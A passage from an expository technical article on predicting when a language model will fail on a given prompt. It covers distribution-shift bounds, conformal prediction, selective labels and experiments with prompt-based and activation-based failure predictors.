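The operator can estimate the old error, $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$, from held-out records.

The divergence $\hat d$ measures the difference between the old and new prompts using the classifiers in $H$. Each pair of classifiers disagrees on some fraction of a sample of old prompts and some fraction of a sample of new ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair. Calculating it doesn't require knowing whether the model failed on any of the prompts.

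The square-root term accounts for sampling error, since $\hat d$ is estimated from only $m$ old and $m$ new prompts. $D$ is the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of points that the classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible $H$ is.

Finally, $\lambda$ is the lowest total error on old and new prompts that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve. If no classifier in $H$ does well on both sets, we can't expect training on the old prompts to produce a good classifier for the new ones. Measuring $\lambda$ requires outcomes for the new prompts, which the operator doesn't have.

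In the running example, a classifier that never flags anything is wrong on 4.8% of old prompts and, after the mix changes to half and half, on 16% of new ones. Let $H$ contain the four possible rules: flag nothing, everything, only short questions or only long tasks. The share of long tasks rises by 40 points, so $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat d$ is 0.40. Flagging nothing has the lowest total error, so $\lambda$ is $4.8\% + 16\% = 20.8\%$. Even without sampling error, the bound is $4.8\% + 40\% + 20.8\% = 65.6\%$, about four times the true error.

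The bound is looser with realistic features. A linear classifier on an embedding of 1,024 numbers has a VC dimension of 1,025. With 100,000 old and 100,000 new prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term alone is about 2, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly 260 million prompts of each kind. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what matters than for calculating an error rate. It also covers only yes-or-no mistakes, so a low bound doesn't show that the predictor is calibrated.

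### Why new prompts alone can't reveal the failure rate

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, no method can do without a small $\lambda$ by making better use of the new prompts. Their simplest example places inputs at regular intervals along a line. If the inputs are prompts, the old ones sit at the odd positions and all succeed, and the new ones sit at the even positions and all fail. The two groups are spread so evenly that their divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because the groups share no positions and so no prompt has changed its outcome. Yet a simple cut-off rule trained on the old prompts is wrong about almost all of the new ones.

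The general proof uses two possible worlds with the same old records and the same new prompts, but opposite outcomes for those prompts. A learning method gets the same data in both worlds, so whatever it predicts, its error rates on the new prompts in the two worlds add up to 100%. In at least one world, it therefore has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on half or more of the new prompts. Covariate shift combined with only a small divergence, or only a small $\lambda$, is therefore not enough to guarantee success. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are enough, even without covariate shift.

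Reweighting can also do harm if its assumption fails. Another pair of examples from the impossibility paper, retold here with prompt length as the feature, shows how. Nearly all old prompts succeed, except for a band of rather long ones. The very longest prompts succeed. The predictor can use only a single cut-off, predicting failure for every prompt above it. Trained on all old records, it puts the cut-off at the start of the band and so predicts failure for the longest prompts too. Suppose all new prompts are of the longest kind. If they still succeed, the original predictor is always wrong and a reweighted one is almost always right. If a model update has made them fail, the original predictor is always right and the reweighted one is almost always wrong. The old records and the new prompts are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether reweighting will help or harm.

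In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that estimating a classifier's overall accuracy on new data is, in general, as hard as improving the classifier. Even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, the accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions allow a single possible relation between inputs and outcomes in the new data. Assuming covariate shift meets this condition if every kind of new input occurs in the old data. Assuming label shift also meets it, but gives a different answer. A method that is right under one assumption is therefore wrong under the other, as with the 16% and 77% in the table above.

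These are worst-case results, and real shifts may be easier to handle than alternating points on a line. Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method for models that report a confidence with each answer. It uses old data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate. The share of new examples below that threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new data. Across several image and text benchmarks with various shifts, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their theorem implies that the method must fail on some shifts, and they tested it on ordinary classifiers rather than on records of language-model failures. Still, its accuracy suggests that the worst cases aren't typical.

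Unlabelled prompts can also help a learner. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which a large unlabelled sample reduces the number of labelled records needed. But even under very strong assumptions, the total sample has to grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and the number of possible prompts is extremely large.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

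Conformal prediction turns any predictor, even a bad one, into one with a guaranteed hit rate. For each new prompt it returns a set of possible outcomes, which may be "success", "failure" or both, and a hit means that the set contains the actual outcome. The operator chooses a target hit rate of $1-\alpha$, say 90%, and sets aside $n$ records that the predictor hasn't seen. Each record gets a surprise score equal to 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, as the limit. For a new prompt, the set includes every outcome whose surprise score would be no higher than the limit.

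The set then contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided the data are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of the old records and the new prompt are equally likely. The new surprise score is then equally likely to land at any position in the sorted list, so it exceeds the limit at most 10% of the time when $\alpha = 0.1$.

In the running example, suppose the predictor is perfect and outputs a failure probability of 2% for short questions and 30% for long tasks. A success then has a surprise score of 0.02 on a short question and 0.30 on a long task. A failure scores 0.98 on a short question and 0.70 on a long task. In the old mix, 88.2% of records are successes on short questions and 7% are successes on long tasks, so the limit is 0.30 and the method returns "success" for every prompt.

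| Mix and method | Short questions | Long tasks | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix, ordinary method | "success", right 98% of the time | "success", right 70% of the time | 95.2% |
| Half and half, ordinary method | "success", right 98% of the time | "success", right 70% of the time | 84% |
| Half and half, weighted method | "success", right 98% of the time | "success or failure", always right | 99% |

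When the mix changes, the ordinary method misses its 90% target. Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting each old surprise score by the importance weight of its record before finding the limit. In the example, the limit rises to 0.70 and the method returns both "success" and "failure" for long tasks, so an operator learns nothing about whether those tasks will fail.

They tested the repair on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using intervals meant to contain the true noise level 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the ordinary intervals contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised the rate under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights, although the rate varied more from split to split. The test was an easy one, because the data had only five features and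 the researchers had created the shift themselves with a simple formula. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the guarantee depends on the shift being a covariate shift and on accurate weights, which are hard to estimate when there are many features.

### Why the guarantee doesn't extend to a single prompt

The 90% is an average over prompts. In the first row of the table, the method exceeds its target overall but is wrong on 30% of long tasks. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients on average but might never be right for patients under 25.

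A guarantee for every individual patient is impossible without assumptions about the data. If the outcome is a number such as blood pressure and the features vary continuously, the prediction intervals would have to be infinitely long on average. Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker requirement, that forecasts be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to be wrong about only 0.5% of all patients, since those errors can't make up more than 5% of any such group. They proved that no method can do much better, so the intervals have to be nearly as wide as those for 99.5% coverage. It is more practical to guarantee coverage for a limited set of groups chosen in advance. For example, an operator could calibrate short questions and long tasks separately.

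Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, showed that a prompt's failure probability is just as hard to estimate from records in which no prompt repeats and each has a single yes-or-no outcome. If 30% of the outcomes are failures, every prompt might have a 30% failure probability, or 30% of prompts might always fail and the rest never. Records with one outcome per prompt can't distinguish these cases, so an interval that is valid in both must include 0 or 1 most of the time. By Barber's formula, if every prompt has a 30% failure probability, 90% intervals must be at least 83 percentage points wide on average, however many records there are. If every prompt has a 2% failure probability, they must be at least 10 points wide on average.

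A tester can give a language model the same prompt many times, which most kinds of data don't allow. Fifty answers per prompt would easily be enough to tell whether every prompt fails 30% of the time or each prompt either always fails or never does. If most of the tested prompts fail about 30% of the time, this shows that most new prompts from the same source will too, but a particular new prompt could still be an exception.

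Another option is to describe prompts by coarse features. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), intervals can shrink as records accumulate if the number of distinct inputs is far below the square of the number of records, but not if it is far above. If prompts are divided only into long and short tasks, 10,000 records are plenty. But the resulting estimate describes the average long task, and a particular long task may be much riskier or safer.

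### The floor that randomness sets

Even a predictor that knew every failure probability exactly would not get a perfect Brier score. If a prompt has failure probability $p$ and the predictor outputs $g$, the expected squared error is

$$E[(g - Y)^2] = (g-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the outcome and doesn't depend on the predictor, so the Brier score averaged over all prompts can't fall below $E[p(1-p)]$.

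Suppose the model's failure probability is $p = 0.02$ on every short question and $p = 0.30$ on every long task. In the old mix, which is 90% short questions and 10% long tasks, the lowest achievable expected Brier score is $0.9 \times 0.0196 + 0.1 \times 0.21 = 0.0386$. A constant guess of 4.8% scores 0.0457, so knowing every prompt's $p$ exactly improves the score by only 15%. Randomness also limits the ideal predictor's AUROC to 0.78, because the model fails on some short questions and succeeds on most long tasks.

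The floor depends on how the risk is spread within each group. If 30% of long tasks always failed and the other 70% never did, their contribution to the floor would be zero, and better features could in principle identify the bad ones. A predictor that only has the features $z$ can at best output $m(z)$, the average failure probability of prompts with those features, and its expected Brier score splits into three parts:

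$$E[(g(z)-m(z))^2] + E[(m(z)-p)^2] + E[p(1-p)].$$

More records or better calibration can reduce the gap between $g$ and $m$. Closing the gap between $m$ and $p$ requires better features, and no change to the predictor can reduce the remainder.

An operator can measure the floor by drawing two independent answers to each prompt in a random sample. The answers split, with one failing and the other succeeding, with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the floor is half the share of prompts whose answers split. If 42% of long tasks give split answers, their floor is 0.21, and a predictor that scores 0.22 on them can barely improve. If only 4% do, the floor is 0.02, and the same score leaves a lot of room for improvement.

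### Outcomes that a filter hides

When an operator uses the predictor to block risky prompts, the predictor changes its own future training data. Suppose the system rejects every prompt with a predicted risk above 20%, and this includes all long tasks. The new records then contain only short questions, and the measured failure rate drops to 2%. If an update later makes long tasks safe, the records won't show it. Sending risky prompts to a stronger model also hides how the original model would perform on them, because the records contain the stronger model's results instead.

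Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalizing it in machine learning and points to an older, related problem in medicine called verification bias. Doctors who order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill get a misleading picture of how accurate their first impressions are.

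Retraining can correct the filter's estimate for a kind of prompt it wrongly accepts, because the failures appear in the records, but a kind it wrongly rejects produces no new evidence. If a group of prompts has a true failure rate of 15% and its first 20 answers are on record, there is a 17% chance that five or more of them failed. That would put the estimate above the 20% cut-off, and the filter would block the whole group permanently. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved a general version of this for a model that retrains only on the cases it accepts. If a kind of case shares no features with the rest and lies close to the cut-off, the model may reject it forever, and the losses grow in proportion to time.

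Retraining can even make a good model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs a case where a single round of retraining on accepted cases moves the model as far from the right answer as its settings permit, even though the population never changes. The paper recommends keeping the rejected cases in the training data and assuming the worst about their outcomes, within plausible limits. If nothing is known about those outcomes, the limits are 0 and 1. The range from 12.8% to 32.8% came from the same reasoning. In a simulated lending example, the method came close to the results of retraining with every outcome known.

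Importance weighting can't recover the missing outcomes when there is a strict cut-off, because there are no accepted cases beyond it to reweight. This may partly explain why De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, found that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-maker used only recorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results if acceptance is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and if every kind of case has some chance of acceptance.

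An operator can meet both conditions by letting a random 5% of blocked prompts through and counting each of them 20 times. Out of 1,000 long tasks, the model would answer about 50 and fail on about 15. Accepting these failures isn't always worth it. Jiang and colleagues mention a study of spam filters in which random acceptance did worse than simple retraining. They prefer to accept cases whose estimates are still uncertain, which in the example would mean collecting more than 20 answers before blocking the group.

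The operator of a language model can still test a prompt it has blocked, whereas a bank can't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. The model answers the prompt and the judge grades the answer, without the user seeing it. This takes only computing time if the model just writes text. If the model sends emails or changes files, the operator needs to run it in a safe copy of its environment.

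### Assumptions an operator can and can't check

Old predictions carry over only if the model, its settings and the judge stay the same. Whoever runs the model can make sure of this. Customers of a hosted service can check for changes by running a fixed set of old prompts every week, several times each, and comparing the failure rates. A clear change in the rates means something has changed, but stable rates don't rule out changes that affect other kinds of prompt.

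New prompts also have to resemble old ones, and testing this requires only the prompts. If a classifier can easily distinguish new prompts from old ones, or if some importance weights become very large, the predictor is extrapolating. These checks detect only differences that the features capture, so they would miss a switch from summaries to proofs if length were the only feature.

Estimates for individual prompts also assume that prompts with similar features have similar failure probabilities. A tester can check this by sampling many answers to each prompt in pairs of similar prompts and comparing the failure rates within each pair. If the rates are close, the assumption becomes more plausible for other prompts from the same source, but it could still be false for any one of them.

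Only graded answers to new prompts can show whether prompts with the same features still fail as often as before. The operator has to pick these prompts at random, before any filter removes some of them. Checking a high failure rate doesn't take many answers. With 100 long tasks, the operator can measure a rate of 30% to within about 9 percentage points. With 1,000 short questions, the operator can measure a rate of 2% to within about 0.9 points. A few graded answers help most where there were none. If the operator grades 100 answers in the unfamiliar language and finds ten failures, the failure rate there is probably between 5% and 18%. If the other rates haven't changed, the range for the overall failure rate shrinks from 12.8–32.8% to about 13.8–16.3%.

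## Experiments with predictors that read only the prompt

The simplest predictors use only the text of the prompt, so they work even for a model available only as an online service. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed proposed assessors in 2022 to make use of question-by-question results, which are usually reported only as an average.

### An early success with spreadsheet entries

*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to data wrangling, which involves putting spreadsheet entries into a uniform format. A prompt might show one date rewritten in the desired format, followed by another for the model to rewrite. A single random forest of 100 decision trees predicted failures for four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models. Its inputs included the model's identity and size, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and 54 yes-or-no facts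 about each piece of text, such as whether it contains an @ sign or starts with a digit.

On new questions from the same collection, the predictor's AUROC was 0.92 for the GPT-3 models combined and a little under 0.9 for the Google models. GPT-3's own confidence in its answers did slightly better, at 0.93, but it is available only after the model has run. In another test, the researchers rejected every prompt with less than a 1% predicted chance of success. This removed about 22% of the prompts and 46% of all failures, but also 226 correct answers. The model had answered 4.2% of the rejected prompts correctly, so the predictor underestimated their chance of success, although rejecting them was still worthwhile.

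The design of the test partly explains why such crude features reach a high AUROC. Some prompts contained ten worked examples and others none. In earlier work, the largest GPT-3 had scored 56% with one example and almost 90% with ten, so a predictor that only counted examples would have separated many failures from successes. Features like the @ sign are also specific to this kind of task and would be of little use for questions about law.

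### Forty-one models on one exam

*PredictaBoard* applied the same approach to a harder exam and a wider range of models. Pacchiardi and colleagues collected MMLU-Pro results for 38 open models and three versions of GPT-4o. They converted each question into numbers in four ways, using an OpenAI embedding, Word2Vec, FastText and n-grams. Word2Vec and FastText are older methods that give each word its own vector, and n-grams record which short sequences of words occur in the text. On each representation they trained XGBoost and two versions of logistic regression that penalize large weights differently, which gave 492 combinations of model, representation and classifier.

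Most predictors did about as well as guessing, and some did slightly worse. Only a few were noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15 (a constant guess gets 0). No text representation was consistently best. XGBoost had lower Winkler's scores than logistic regression, which suggests that it was poorly calibrated. The team also trained small language models as predictors, but these were not competitive. People don't seem to be much better at the task. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online game by Nicholas Carlini in which players predicting GPT-4's successes did only marginally better than random guessing.

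The high AUROCs were all for accurate target models, though not every accurate model was easy to predict. The OpenAI embedding produced better Winkler's scores than simpler features for accurate models but worse scores for inaccurate ones, for which no predictor beat a constant guess. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a classifier with many features picks up accidental patterns in the training records. We should expect this if a weak model mostly guesses on a multiple-choice exam, because which questions it gets right is then largely a matter of luck.

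They also looked at the most surprising cases for one version of GPT-4o. The five failures the predictor had rated safest were short questions, many of which looked straightforward. The five successes it had rated riskiest were very long questions, many of them about law or engineering. They considered the predictor's estimates reasonable and attributed the errors to the language model. That may be right, but ten extreme cases are weak evidence, since any predictor's worst errors will look surprising.

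### The accuracy-rejection curve

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how many prompts the system can safely accept, which an operator can't work out from an AUROC of 0.7. To draw the curve, the operator rejects the riskiest prompts first and records the target model's accuracy on those that remain.

Suppose a model answers 400 questions and gets 75% of them right, the accuracy of the best model in *PredictaBoard*. A predictor sorts the questions into four groups of 100, from safest to riskiest, and the model fails on 8, 18, 30 and 44 questions in those groups. This predictor has an AUROC of 0.70.

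| Questions accepted | Share rejected | Accuracy on accepted questions |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0% | 75% |
| Three safest groups | 25% | 81% |
| Two safest groups | 50% | 87% |
| Safest group only | 75% | 92% |

An operator who needs 80% accuracy can accept three quarters of the questions. One who needs 90% can accept only a quarter, and one who needs 95% can't accept any. A predictor no better than chance would leave accuracy at 75% however many questions it rejected, while a perfect one would raise it to 100% by rejecting a quarter of them.

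Pacchiardi and colleagues found the same steep fall in their data. With a required accuracy of 80%, the best combinations of model and predictor could accept a good share of MMLU-Pro questions, but this is a modest target for a model that gets 75% right without a predictor. The share dropped drastically at 90% and was close to zero for every combination above 95%. The ranking of the combinations also changed with the required accuracy. Operators should therefore compare predictors at the accuracy their application needs, because the predictor that performs best on average may not be the best at that level.

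The curve deliberately measures the target model and the predictor together, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. The accepted share can therefore improve when the model improves, even if the predictor stays the same.

The researchers then tested the predictors on BIG-Bench Hard without any further training. Accepted shares, AUROCs and Winkler's scores were all lower, and calibration worsened the most. The combinations that did best on MMLU-Pro did not do best on BIG-Bench Hard, so testing on familiar questions was a poor way to choose a predictor for unfamiliar ones. Accepted shares may have fallen partly because GPT-4o, the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro, had no results on BIG-Bench Hard. Because most of these predictors barely beat guessing even on familiar questions, the experiment can't show how well a good predictor would carry over to new ones.

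### A shared predictor for new models

*PredictaBoard* trains a separate predictor for every target model, which requires thousands of graded answers per model. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi et al., 2024) trains one predictor shared across models, and applying it to a new model requires only that model's results on 100 reference questions. The predictor's input consists of the embedding of a question, $f(x)$, and a list $g(m)$ of zeros and ones that records which reference questions the model $m$ answered correctly. The training data pair every earlier model with every training question.

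Some classifiers cannot make full use of such input. Logistic regression would give each pair the score $a \cdot g(m) + b \cdot f(x)$. For a given model, the first term is the same for every question, so the reference results could only raise or lower all the model's estimates together, and every model would get the same ranking of questions. To predict that one model is weak at arithmetic and another at causal reasoning, the classifier has to let the effect of one part depend on the other, as decision trees can.

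On questions similar to the training questions, the shared predictor did about as well as predictors made for each new model, which could use roughly 26,000 graded answers from that model. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods tested. OpenAI's embeddings beat Word2Vec, FastText and n-grams here, but their advantage was not consistent in *PredictaBoard*.

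When the researchers held out whole kinds of reasoning, all the predictors became much less accurate and no method was clearly the best. This suggests that predictors of this design don't generalize well to new kinds of reasoning. It doesn't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that language models are inherently hard to predict, because predictors that use other features might do better. Some of the same researchers soon reported better results with different features.

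### Rating what each question demands

An embedding mostly captures what a question is about, and questions on the same topic can be easy or hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to measure difficulty directly. (*Nature* published a version in 2026; the figures here are from the preprint.) They wrote rubrics for 18 demands a question can make on whoever answers it. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five concern fields of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it.

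GPT-4o rates every question on each demand, from 0 for none to 5 or more. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader has to work out where Sally will look. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options. To check the ratings, five people applied the same rubrics to a sample of questions and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the agreed levels (1 would mean an identical order).

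The ratings make it possible to explain a prediction. Suppose a model can handle levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four demands, and a question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question requires level 4 on the second demand and the model can handle only level 2. The actual predictor is a random forest, which is more flexible than this comparison. It takes the 19 numbers as input and learns from the results of one target model.

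Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to ADeLe, their collection of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and ran 15 language models on it. They compared their predictor with a random forest that used GloVe embeddings, another older kind of word vector, and with Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question. In the first test, the training data for all three predictors included other questions from the same tasks. In the second, the researchers withheld entire tasks. The table gives averages over the 15 language models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

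| Input to the predictor | AUROC, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.08 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked the questions as well as the demand ratings did, but its probabilities were less accurate. On new tasks, the ratings did better on both measures. An average calibration error of two percentage points is small enough for many purposes.

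The hardest test withheld entire benchmarks. The AUROC of the ratings fell to 0.75 and their calibration error rose to 0.04, while the other two predictors got much worse. Most of the fall came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their AUROCs fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Most leading models now reason like this, so the larger fall is more relevant. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to gaps in the training data, which lack many combinations of demands and contain few questions that are too hard for the best models. They expect broader data to make predictions as accurate on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, which is plausible but still a hypothesis.

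The random forest could be expensive to use in practice, because GPT-4o must produce 18 ratings for every new prompt. Training it took only four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the fine-tuned Llama. Zhou and colleagues point out that they had to rate their collection only once for all target models, but an operator would pay for new ratings with each request. If the target model is small and cheap, rating a prompt could easily cost more than answering it.

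### Why these results are better than PredictaBoard's

The demand ratings explain only a small part of the difference between the two studies on familiar tasks. Both studies included GPT-4o as a target model. On the ADeLe questions, plain GloVe embeddings predicted its successes with an AUROC of 0.85, and the ratings raised this to 0.88. In *PredictaBoard*, the best predictors for any model were near 0.7, even with the more advanced OpenAI embeddings available. The comparison also shows that *PredictaBoard*'s many weak models, which lowered its typical result, can't be the whole explanation. The choice of metric matters little too, since both studies report AUROC and the average for the demand ratings is still 0.83 without the extra weight for accurate models.

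That leaves the questions as the most likely cause. ADeLe mixes benchmarks of very different difficulty, from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so a predictor can do well by identifying which benchmark a question comes from. Suppose a model gets 90% right on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one of the same size. A predictor that uses only the question's benchmark has an AUROC of 0.81. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects but is a single multiple-choice exam, and its questions differ less in form and difficulty than ADeLe's.

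Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, measured this effect on 17 benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them act, for example by running code or browsing the web. They gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark. This estimate can't rank tasks within a benchmark, yet its AUROC was 0.81. Part of that score came from differences between agents, because the test pooled the results of 497 agents and strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Even when all tasks were given the same difficulty, the AUROC was 0.72. Zhou and colleagues scored each target model separately, which kept differences between models from affecting the score, but their tests on familiar tasks still pooled the benchmarks.

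Whether this counts as inflation depends on how the predictor is used. An operator whose users ask for everything from date arithmetic to olympiad proofs benefits a lot from knowing which kinds of request are risky. For a company that runs one kind of task, the better guide is the result on a single exam, where the best predictors reached about 0.7.

The choice of features matters more when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. When Zhou and colleagues withheld whole tasks from training, AUROC fell by 0.065 for predictors that used embeddings but only 0.029 for those that used demand ratings. This is probably because a classifier can learn from embeddings that a model often fails chemistry questions, which doesn't help with a new task about tax law, whereas a rating for logical reasoning means the same thing in both. The variety of the training data probably helped too, since *PredictaBoard*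 trained its predictors on a single exam before testing them on BIG-Bench Hard. MMLU-Pro is one of the 20 benchmarks in ADeLe, so training a predictor on the demand ratings for MMLU-Pro alone and testing it on BIG-Bench Hard could separate the two explanations.

No target model in either study is newer than early 2025. The rubrics were designed to remain usable with later models, but the predictors have to be retrained on new results whenever the target model changes.

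### When a small rewording changes the outcome

Two wordings of the same question have nearly the same features, whether the features are embeddings or demand ratings, so they get nearly the same estimate. If the target model answers one wording correctly and fails on the other, the predictor will usually miss the difference.

Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, built a dataset of such cases called PromptSET. They took 11,469 factual questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA and had language models reword each one nine times. In one example, Llama 3.1 correctly named the actor who played Newman in the comedy series *Seinfeld*, but answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star" when the question was worded slightly differently.

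The dataset probably overstates how fragile the models are. Some rewordings change the question. For example, "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" became a question about a "geographical location", and the answer "Sudan's confluence" was marked wrong because it wasn't Khartoum. The dataset also has only one answer per wording. A model that is right half the time on a question would give a mix of right and wrong answers even if all ten wordings were identical.

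Several types of predictor did poorly on PromptSET. When Razavi and colleagues asked Llama whether it could answer each prompt, it said yes almost every time and was right for only 47% of TriviaQA prompts and 17% of HotpotQA prompts. BERT, an older language model that they trained on the records, was right for 66% of TriviaQA prompts. The published scores imply that the target model failed on about 55% of those prompts, so BERT was about 11 points more accurate than always predicting failure. On HotpotQA, the most accurate predictor was right for 71% of prompts, while always predicting failure would have been right for about 89%. A predictor that is less accurate than this constant guess can still rank prompts usefully, but accuracy doesn't measure ranking.

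Rewordings can also serve as extra input. *VAP3*, an anonymous manuscript, describes a predictor that compares each prompt with its rewordings and averages the results. It reports an accuracy of 69% on TriviaQA and 73% on HotpotQA, ahead of every earlier method in its table. The HotpotQA comparison seems unfair. The older methods' scores are the same as in the PromptSET paper and imply that the target model succeeded on 11% of prompts, while the new method's scores imply that it succeeded on 23%. At that rate, always predicting failure would be right 77% of the time, which is more often than the new predictor.

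These accuracies do not directly measure whether a predictor can tell a good wording from a bad one, because most of the prompts in the test ask different questions. A predictor could reach 66% by recognizing hard questions, even if it treated all ten wordings of each question alike. To measure sensitivity to wording, a researcher would have to compute the AUROC separately within each question.

### Task averages and single prompts

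Predicting a model's average score on a task is easier than predicting its success on one prompt. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each of 400 questions. Even a perfect predictor can't do better than a coin toss on any single answer, but its prediction that the model will get between 45% and 55% of the questions right will be correct about 95% of the time. If a predictor overestimates the chance of success on some questions and underestimates it on others, these errors also partly cancel out in the average. Errors shared by all the questions don't cancel, so a predictor that overestimates success by ten points on every prompt in an unfamiliar language will also overestimate the average on those prompts by ten points.

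*Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026) presents a benchmark for forecasts of this kind, covering six tasks that include translation, code generation and mathematical reasoning. A forecasting system can consult a collection of published results from which the researchers have removed some papers. It must estimate a model family's score on a task in a given language, or decide which model or language will do best. Such a forecast can help a company choose a model for a new market, but not decide which requests to send to a person. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. If that figure is used to predict success on each problem, the easiest and the hardest get the same chance. They add that such averages poorly predict even the average on other mathematics tests.

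Between these two levels lies the difficulty of a single task for agents in general. Krsteski and Meyer estimated it by fitting

$$\Pr(\text{agent } a \text{ succeeds on task } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - \beta_t)}}$$

to the results, where $\theta_a$ is the ability of the agent and $\beta_t$ the difficulty of the task. They then tried to predict the difficulty of each of 5,230 tasks, relative to others in its benchmark, from information available before any agent had tried it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about the task, and smaller models measured how predictable each word of that reasoning was. The predictor combined these measurements with embeddings, the structure of the task description and facts about the benchmark.

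The predicted and actual difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it didn't. If the difficulties follow a bell curve, these correlations mean that about 64% and 58% of pairs of tasks were put in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions from embeddings alone had a correlation of 0.11 on benchmarks represented in the training data and 0.02 on new ones. These results fit the explanation for ADeLe's high AUROCs, because much of the apparent accuracy disappears once the differences between benchmarks are removed.

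A predictor that reads only the prompt can't distinguish two attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines benchmarks on which the same agent tried each task several times. A predictor that knew the difficulty of every task reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 when the researchers pooled all the attempts, but only 0.5, the same as guessing, when they compared attempts at the same task. A prompt-only predictor can therefore help decide how much computing time each task should get, but not when to stop an attempt that is going wrong.

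The 0.945 also shows that better features could improve prediction considerably. On at least some of these benchmarks, whether the agent failed depended mostly on the task and little on chance. Predictors that work from the text recover only a fraction of the information that the task carries about failure. Some of the rest may be in the target model's activations while it processes the prompt.

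## Experiments with predictors that read the model's internal state

A predictor that uses only text has to learn from past results which prompts make a particular model fail. The model's internal state as it processes a prompt may already contain some of this information, because that state depends on what the model learned in training. A probe estimates the chance of failure from the internal state.

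### How a probe works

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). After each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer updates. A token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so researchers usually use the last token's vector, which can contain information from the whole prompt.

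To collect training data, a researcher runs each prompt through the model and stores the vector $h$ at one layer and position, before any output. The model then answers, and a judge labels the answer. Logistic regression finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ for which

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

best matches the records, and the failure probability is 1 minus this number. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, with successes towards one end and failures towards the other. The researcher tries many layers and keeps the one that does best on records set aside for the purpose. A new prompt then takes one pass through the model and one weighted sum.

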